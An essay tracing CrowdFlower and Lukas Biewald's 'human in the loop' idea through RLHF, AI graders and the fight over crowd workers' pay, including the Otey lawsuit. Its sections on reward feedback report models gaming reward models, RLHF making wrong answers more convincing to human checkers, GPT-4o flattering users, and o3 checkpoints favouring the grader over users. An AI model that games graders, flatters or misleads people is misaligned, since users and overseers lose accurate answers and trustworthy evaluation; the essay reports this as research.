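A person has a 50% chance of preferring answer A if its score equals the other answer's, a 73% chance if it is one point higher, and an 88% chance if it is two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so a high score means people would probably prefer that answer to others, but it could still be wrong.

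In the last step, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model:

objective = r(answer) − λ × (drift from the earlier model)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the language model may discover strange answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

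In a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger.

In RLHF, as in Biewald's loop, people judge a limited number of a model's outputs, and a model trained on their judgments handles far more than they could. But in his loop, a person's answer also becomes the final answer for that case. A chatbot normally answers the user without waiting for a labeler, even when its confidence is low, so any human judgment of that answer can only improve later ones. CrowdFlower's gold questions are also hard to use in RLHF, since they work only where one answer is clearly better.

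### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

The reward model learns what people like, which is not always what is true or useful. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it "just a vibe check" in a post that Willison (2024) quoted. He said developers can't run RLHF for long because the language model learns to game the reward model.

People's judgments can also be wrong before any reward model learns from them. In the 2025 conference paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. More time or expertise would presumably have helped, but both make labels more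 expensive.

Feedback from users can cause similar problems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to this behavior.

Having more people judge each answer doesn't necessarily help. In September 2025, Biewald interviewed Edwin Chen, the founder of the data company Surge AI, for the Weights & Biases episode *The Startup Powering the Data Behind AGI*. According to the episode notes, they discussed why agreement between labelers is a poor measure of quality in poetry and mathematics. Two good readers can prefer different poems, and the one person who disagrees about a hard proof may be the only one who spotted the mistake. Chen's company sells skilled labeling, so he has an interest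 in this argument, but it applies equally to CrowdFlower's majority votes.

### Feedback from models and automatic checks

Developers have replaced some of this human judgment with judgments from other models. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model uses them to compare answers. Latent Space's *RLHF 201* attributes the change partly to the price of labeling and partly to doubt about whether people were better judges than models.

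Models had also become good at the kind of work CrowdFlower did. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT's labels for tweets and news articles were, on average, about 25 percentage points more accurate than those of Mechanical Turk workers and cost about a thirtieth as much.

Choosing between a person and a model for each item can work better than relying on either alone. In *Hybrid Preferences*, presented in 2025, Lester James Miranda and colleagues trained a program to predict which comparisons would benefit most from human judgment, then sent those to people and the rest to a model. Reward models trained on the mixture did better than those trained on only human or only model judgments. The method applies Biewald's division of labor to preferences, but it decides when to ask a person by estimating how much the answer would improve the result, whereas his loop used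 the model's confidence.

For some tasks, developers need neither kind of judge, because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model this way without first showing it worked examples. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, the mathematics contest used in the s1 study, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Biewald said on the podcast Learning from Machine Learning in 2025 that DeepSeek had revived developers' interest in doing their own reinforcement learning.

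He had seen the same thing happen in Go, a game he loved. In March 2016, two months after he predicted that people would stay in the loop, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Biewald called the program's success "a real wake up call" in Unusual Ventures' *How Weights & Biases found product-market fit* (2023). That version had learned partly from human games. Later versions learned only by playing themselves, and Biewald said in the 2025 podcast that they found a better style than programs trained on human play. The rules of Go determine who won, so a program can practice without anyone judging its moves, but few business decisions can be scored this way.

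Automatic checks can also reward the wrong thing, for instance when code passes a test without solving the problem. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues examined whether reinforcement learning teaches models to please whatever grades them, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. Because the researchers created the conflict and studied only one run, the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But it suggests that replacing people with a more consistent grader won't by itself make a model do what its users want.

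Biewald predicted that people would remain involved at every step and said this was "not changing any time soon". He counted everyone who tags a friend in a photo or types in a check amount, so this broad prediction could hardly fail. The narrower prediction that companies would keep paying people to label routine cases has held up less well. Biewald said in 2025 that a company that wants to translate something can simply ask a language model. Yet some human work on training data has become very well paid. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Data Factory*, an interview with the head of the labeling company Labelbox, the company's most sought-after experts earn more than $250,000 a year on its platform. Experts in this field now write difficult problems, answer keys and grading standards.

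### The other meaning of "human in the loop"

By "human in the loop," Biewald mostly meant labelers who improve accuracy and supply training data. By that standard, a company should stop using them once a model does the job better. People also use the phrase for a person who is answerable for a decision. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and override them. Someone who wants a doctor or judge to answer for a decision may still want one when the model is more accurate.

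Biewald came closer to this other meaning when he told Moehring that a Tesla driver who has to watch the road and take the wheel is a human in the loop. The driver's job is quite different from the bank customer's, who types in a check amount. The cash machine stops and waits for the customer's answer, while the driver has to notice the car's mistake, perhaps after hours without one, and correct it in time.

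## What the labelers were paid, and the dispute over data labor

Biewald said crowdsourcing was good for labelers too, because it reached people whom ordinary employers did not. "The Internet has this potential to democratize work," he told the news agency AFP in *CrowdFlower cultivating office-free work styles* (2010). He thought it suited people with spare time and people who had trouble with traditional jobs. AFP's examples included mothers at home and residents of refugee camps. At the time, CrowdFlower could call on more than 500,000 people in over 150 countries.

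In his 2011 workshop chapter, Biewald also argued that crowdsourcing made hiring more meritocratic. He said it rewarded "what you know" over "who you know", and that living in Berlin or Jakarta no longer ruled anyone out. The claim has some merit, since CrowdFlower judged labelers mainly by their answers to gold questions. But labelers still needed a computer or phone, an internet connection and usually English. Lilly Irani, who helped build a tool for Mechanical Turk workers to rate customers, told East Bay Express in 2012 that they also had to know Western culture well enough to tell a sneaker from a dress shoe. Location still mattered, because customers on Mechanical Turk could exclude whole countries, and some excluded India, according to Moshe Marvit's 2014 article in The Nation, *How Crowdworkers Became the Ghosts in the Digital Machine*.

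CrowdFlower did try to reach poor people. Zittrain noted in *Work the new digital sweatshops* in 2009 that it sent tasks to Samasource, a nonprofit that brought computer work to people living in poverty, and to refugees at a data center in Kenya. CrowdFlower and Samasource also built GiveWork, an iPhone app on which volunteers did small tasks alongside trainees in poor countries. Biewald told Mitra that Americans checked the overseas work for free, which raised the hourly rate. This help was generous, but a company can't rely on donated labor for its ordinary business.

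The best-known project followed the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti. Survivors texted requests for help to a single number, mostly in Haitian Creole, and aid agencies couldn't translate the messages fast enough. Samasource found Creole speakers, who received the messages through CrowdFlower's software and translated and sorted them so that agencies could send water or doctors. Biewald wrote that hundreds of thousands of Haitians took part, which is hard to believe because Robert Munro, who coordinated the translation, later counted about 80,000 messages. Munro did find that Haitians at home and abroad were the fastest and most accurate translators, which supports Biewald's view that useful skills are spread more widely than jobs.

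Much of the translation was volunteer work, though, so it is weak evidence about pay. Biewald also told Mitra about a trip to Haiti where 80 people in suits and ties turned up for jobs. When the power went out, they kept reading the instruction manuals by the light of their cell phones, but people who want work that badly will also accept very low pay.

### From cents per answer to dollars per hour

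CrowdFlower paid by the task, so a labeler's hourly pay depended on speed and on how much time went unpaid:

hourly pay = 3,600 × (pay per judgment) / (seconds per judgment, including unpaid time)

In the 2010 study of search results, Le and colleagues paid 20 cents for 25 judgments, or 0.8 cents each. At ten seconds a judgment, that is $2.88 an hour. To earn the federal minimum wage of $7.25, a labeler would have had to judge a result every four seconds. Le and colleagues nevertheless called the price "extremely high" for Mechanical Turk and expected it to attract cheaters.

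The ten-second figure is an assumption, and it leaves out unpaid time. Labelers earned nothing unless they passed a training round of 20 items, and 33 of the 149 people who took it failed. If the round was unpaid, someone who passed and then judged 25 results made $1.60 an hour. Labelers also had to find the tasks. In February 2013, Stephanie Costello, a Mechanical Turk worker whom Marvit interviewed, spent about 60 hours a week searching for tasks and doing them. She made about $150 a week, or $2.50 an hour, and about $50 a week the next month.

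Essif reported in *The Sub-Subminimum Wage*, a 2013 article for In These Times, that Biewald had publicly admitted labelers sometimes averaged $2 to $3 an hour. Biewald told Mitra that people who worked hard could make "a rather good living" in a developing country, while in the United States labeling was part-time work. At $2 an hour, 2,000 hours of work a year brings in $4,000, roughly four times Kenya's economic output per person at the time. His claim about developing countries is therefore plausible for anyone who could find that many paid hours, but Costello's experience suggests that this was difficult.

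Paying American labelers the minimum wage would not have cost customers much. At ten seconds a judgment, pay would have risen from 0.8 cents to about 2 cents per judgment. A company labeling 100,000 support tickets once each would have paid labelers about $2,000 instead of $800. If training data was as valuable as Biewald said, many customers could have afforded that. But they had little reason to pay more when people elsewhere would do the same task for less, so the openness that gave people in Jakarta a chance to do the work also held down pay in Ohio.

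### Whether choosing the work makes the pay fair

Biewald's main answer to critics was that labelers chose the work. "Nobody's getting tricked here," he told East Bay Express. He said it was hard to coerce anyone through a computer screen, and that CrowdFlower's surveys consistently found over 90% of labelers satisfied. He also said that the workers weren't the ones complaining, and that they would be angry if the complaints succeeded.

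Rachael Jones, a former neurosurgical assistant with a neck injury, told Marvit that she loved Mechanical Turk because it let her stay home with her children. After 110,000 tasks, she had worked up to about $8 an hour. She wanted better pay but feared that a court ruling against CrowdFlower "could really crush the crowdworking market".

But CrowdFlower had an obvious interest in publicizing its satisfaction figure, and a survey of current labelers leaves out those who have quit. Marvit also interviewed a former teacher he called Laura Henderson, who quit after four months because she could rarely make more than $2 an hour. She moved into a homeless shelter soon afterward.

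Independent surveys also make the work look less like a hobby. *Ethics and tactics* describes a February 2009 survey in which 91% of 878 Mechanical Turk workers said they did it for money, while 42% mentioned passing the time. In another survey a year later, 13% of American respondents and 25% of Indian respondents said it was their main source of income. Biewald's argument is much weaker for these people than for someone with a desk job who labels for sandwich money. That they took the work shows it was better than their alternatives, but those may have been very bad. Minimum wage laws exist because people in that position will agree to almost any rate.

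Biewald seemed to accept accusations of exploitation. In a 2010 interview with O'Reilly Media that Essif quoted, he called them "totally fair criticisms" and said he thought there should be a minimum wage. Two years later, his company argued in court that the existing minimum wage didn't apply to its labelers.

### Otey v. CrowdFlower

Christopher Otey, who did CrowdFlower tasks from Astoria, Oregon, filed the suit in October 2012. He and a second plaintiff, Mary Greth, had found the work through Mechanical Turk. They claimed CrowdFlower had treated them as employees and therefore owed them the minimum wage under federal and Oregon law. Biewald and Van Pelt were defendants alongside the company.

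Neumann reported that CrowdFlower denied any wrongdoing and said it had no idea who Otey was. The company argued that its labelers were independent contractors, and a spokesperson quoted by Nonprofit Quarterly (2015) said they were "free to work whenever". Its standard agreement also said it did not employ them. Catherine Ruckelshaus of the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, told Essif that the workers' intentions didn't matter. Under US law, whether someone is an employee depends largely on how much control the company has over the work, and no single factor settles it.

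The plaintiffs used CrowdFlower's quality checks as evidence against it. Besides the training, feedback and removals, they showed that the company managed the order of labelers' tasks and gave weaker performers lower-paying work. This looked a lot like supervision. Biewald had told AFP that online work could replace a system in which people drove to a building to have someone "watch over them, hire them and fire them", but CrowdFlower's software did much the same online. According to Marvit, Biewald told another audience in 2010 that technology made it possible to find people for ten minutes of work, "pay them the tiny amount of money, and then get rid of them".

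But labelers set their own hours, used their own computers and could stop at any time, as contractors can, so a court could have ruled either way.

In August 2013, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the plaintiffs in *Otey v. Crowdflower, Inc. et al* invite other American labelers to join the case. The plaintiffs had presented evidence that CrowdFlower paid only about half its labelers in cash, at about $1 to $2 an hour, and the rest in credits for online games. Judge Jon Tigar applied the lenient standard used at this stage and left CrowdFlower's counterarguments for later. When the company disputed two factual sentences in his order, the court declined to reconsider them and said both sides could present a complete record at the next stage, but the parties settled before then.

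The court rejected their first settlement in April 2014 and a revised one that December. One problem with the revised version was that unclaimed money would go back to CrowdFlower. The plaintiffs had argued that a large judgment could put the company out of business, and Judge Tigar also wanted proof that it could not afford more. A sealed accountant's statement eventually satisfied him. Less than four years after he approved the settlement, Appen bought CrowdFlower for $175 million up front.

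The court approved the settlement in July 2015, in *Otey et al v. Crowdflower, Inc. et al* (2015). CrowdFlower and its founders agreed to pay $585,507, of which about $297,673 would go to an estimated 19,992 people, or roughly $15 each. Most of the rest covered lawyers and administration. Otey received up to $6,000 and Greth up to $5,000 for representing the group, in addition to their shares, and both agreed not to work for CrowdFlower again. According to Essif, Otey had earlier refused an individual offer of $2,148 and Greth one of $15,000, so Greth probably gave up money by holding out.

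The settlement also shows roughly how much these people had worked. Awards were proportional to earnings. The smallest was $2.09, and nobody who had earned less than $5 qualified, so each award was about 42 cents per dollar earned. At that rate, the group had earned roughly $712,000 from late 2009 to mid-2015, an average of about $36 each. This supports Biewald's description of crowd work in the United States as part-time. But the largest award, $3,230, implies earnings of about $7,700, which at $2 an hour would have taken nearly two years of full-time work.

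Under the settlement, someone who had made $2 an hour recovered only about a sixth of the gap between their pay and the minimum wage. Each dollar earned took half an hour, for which the minimum wage was about $3.63, so the shortfall was $2.63 and the award was 42 cents.

Even paying out the money was difficult, because Mechanical Turk had let people work almost anonymously. The administrator found 3,234 people who had not given a full legal name. The parties proposed that these people might have to show identification and that anyone with a foreign mailing address should get nothing, but the court rejected both changes in October 2015. In January 2016 the court approved a version without them that raised the administration budget from $70,000 to $98,898 and dropped 300 people who had earned less than $5 after Amazon's fee. Penton (2016) reported in *Crowdsourcing Workers' Deal Edits OK'd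 In Min. Wage Suit* that the total stayed at $585,507, so the extra cost presumably came out of the workers' share.

No court decided whether CrowdFlower's labelers were employees. The case also offers little support for Biewald's claim that workers weren't the ones complaining. CrowdFlower's lawyers noted that only one person besides the plaintiffs had joined, but the parties had never sent the notice inviting others to join.

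### Data labor since CrowdFlower

Samasource later became Sama, which OpenAI hired in 2021 to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for harmful text. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that the Kenyan labelers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said the $12.50 also covered benefits, supervisors and other costs, and that it offered counseling. Biewald had praised Samasource for giving people "dignified work", and these were formal jobs with regular hours, but some of the labelers told Time that the work had traumatized them.

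In March 2024 the news site Rest of World reported that Remotasks, a labeling platform owned by Scale AI, had cut off workers in countries including Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, even those with good work records. In 2023 the Washington Post had interviewed 36 current and former Remotasks workers in the Philippines, and all but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or canceled payments. Scale said such problems were extremely rare.

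The high pay of experts at the other end of the market supports Biewald's claim that good training data is valuable, since AI developers evidently pay well when they can't easily replace the person supplying it. But these jobs weaken his claim about open access, because many require an advanced degree or professional experience, which CrowdFlower's labelers didn't need.

American labelers have since brought claims like Otey's against newer companies. One sued Scale AI in December 2024 and another sued Surge AI in May 2025, both arguing that the companies had misclassified them as contractors. Scale denied breaking the law. The US Department of Labor investigated whether Scale complied with federal wage law, but dropped the inquiry in May 2025. Otey's case ended in a settlement, so the new plaintiffs could not rely on it for a ruling on employment status.

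The European Union has tried to make such claims easier to win. A 2024 directive requires courts to presume that someone is an employee if the facts show that a platform controls and directs their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put it into national law. CrowdFlower's training, monitoring and ranking of labelers would have been relevant facts. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, so a platform in Europe can't leave that entirely to a program that scores gold questions.

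The directive protects only people who work inside the EU, so it doesn't cover a labeler in Nairobi, even when the customer is European. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labor standards, is working on rules that could apply more widely. In June 2025 its members decided the rules should include a binding convention on platform work, and they scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and a government that hopes to attract labeling work may worry that if it ratifies, customers will go to a country that hasn't.
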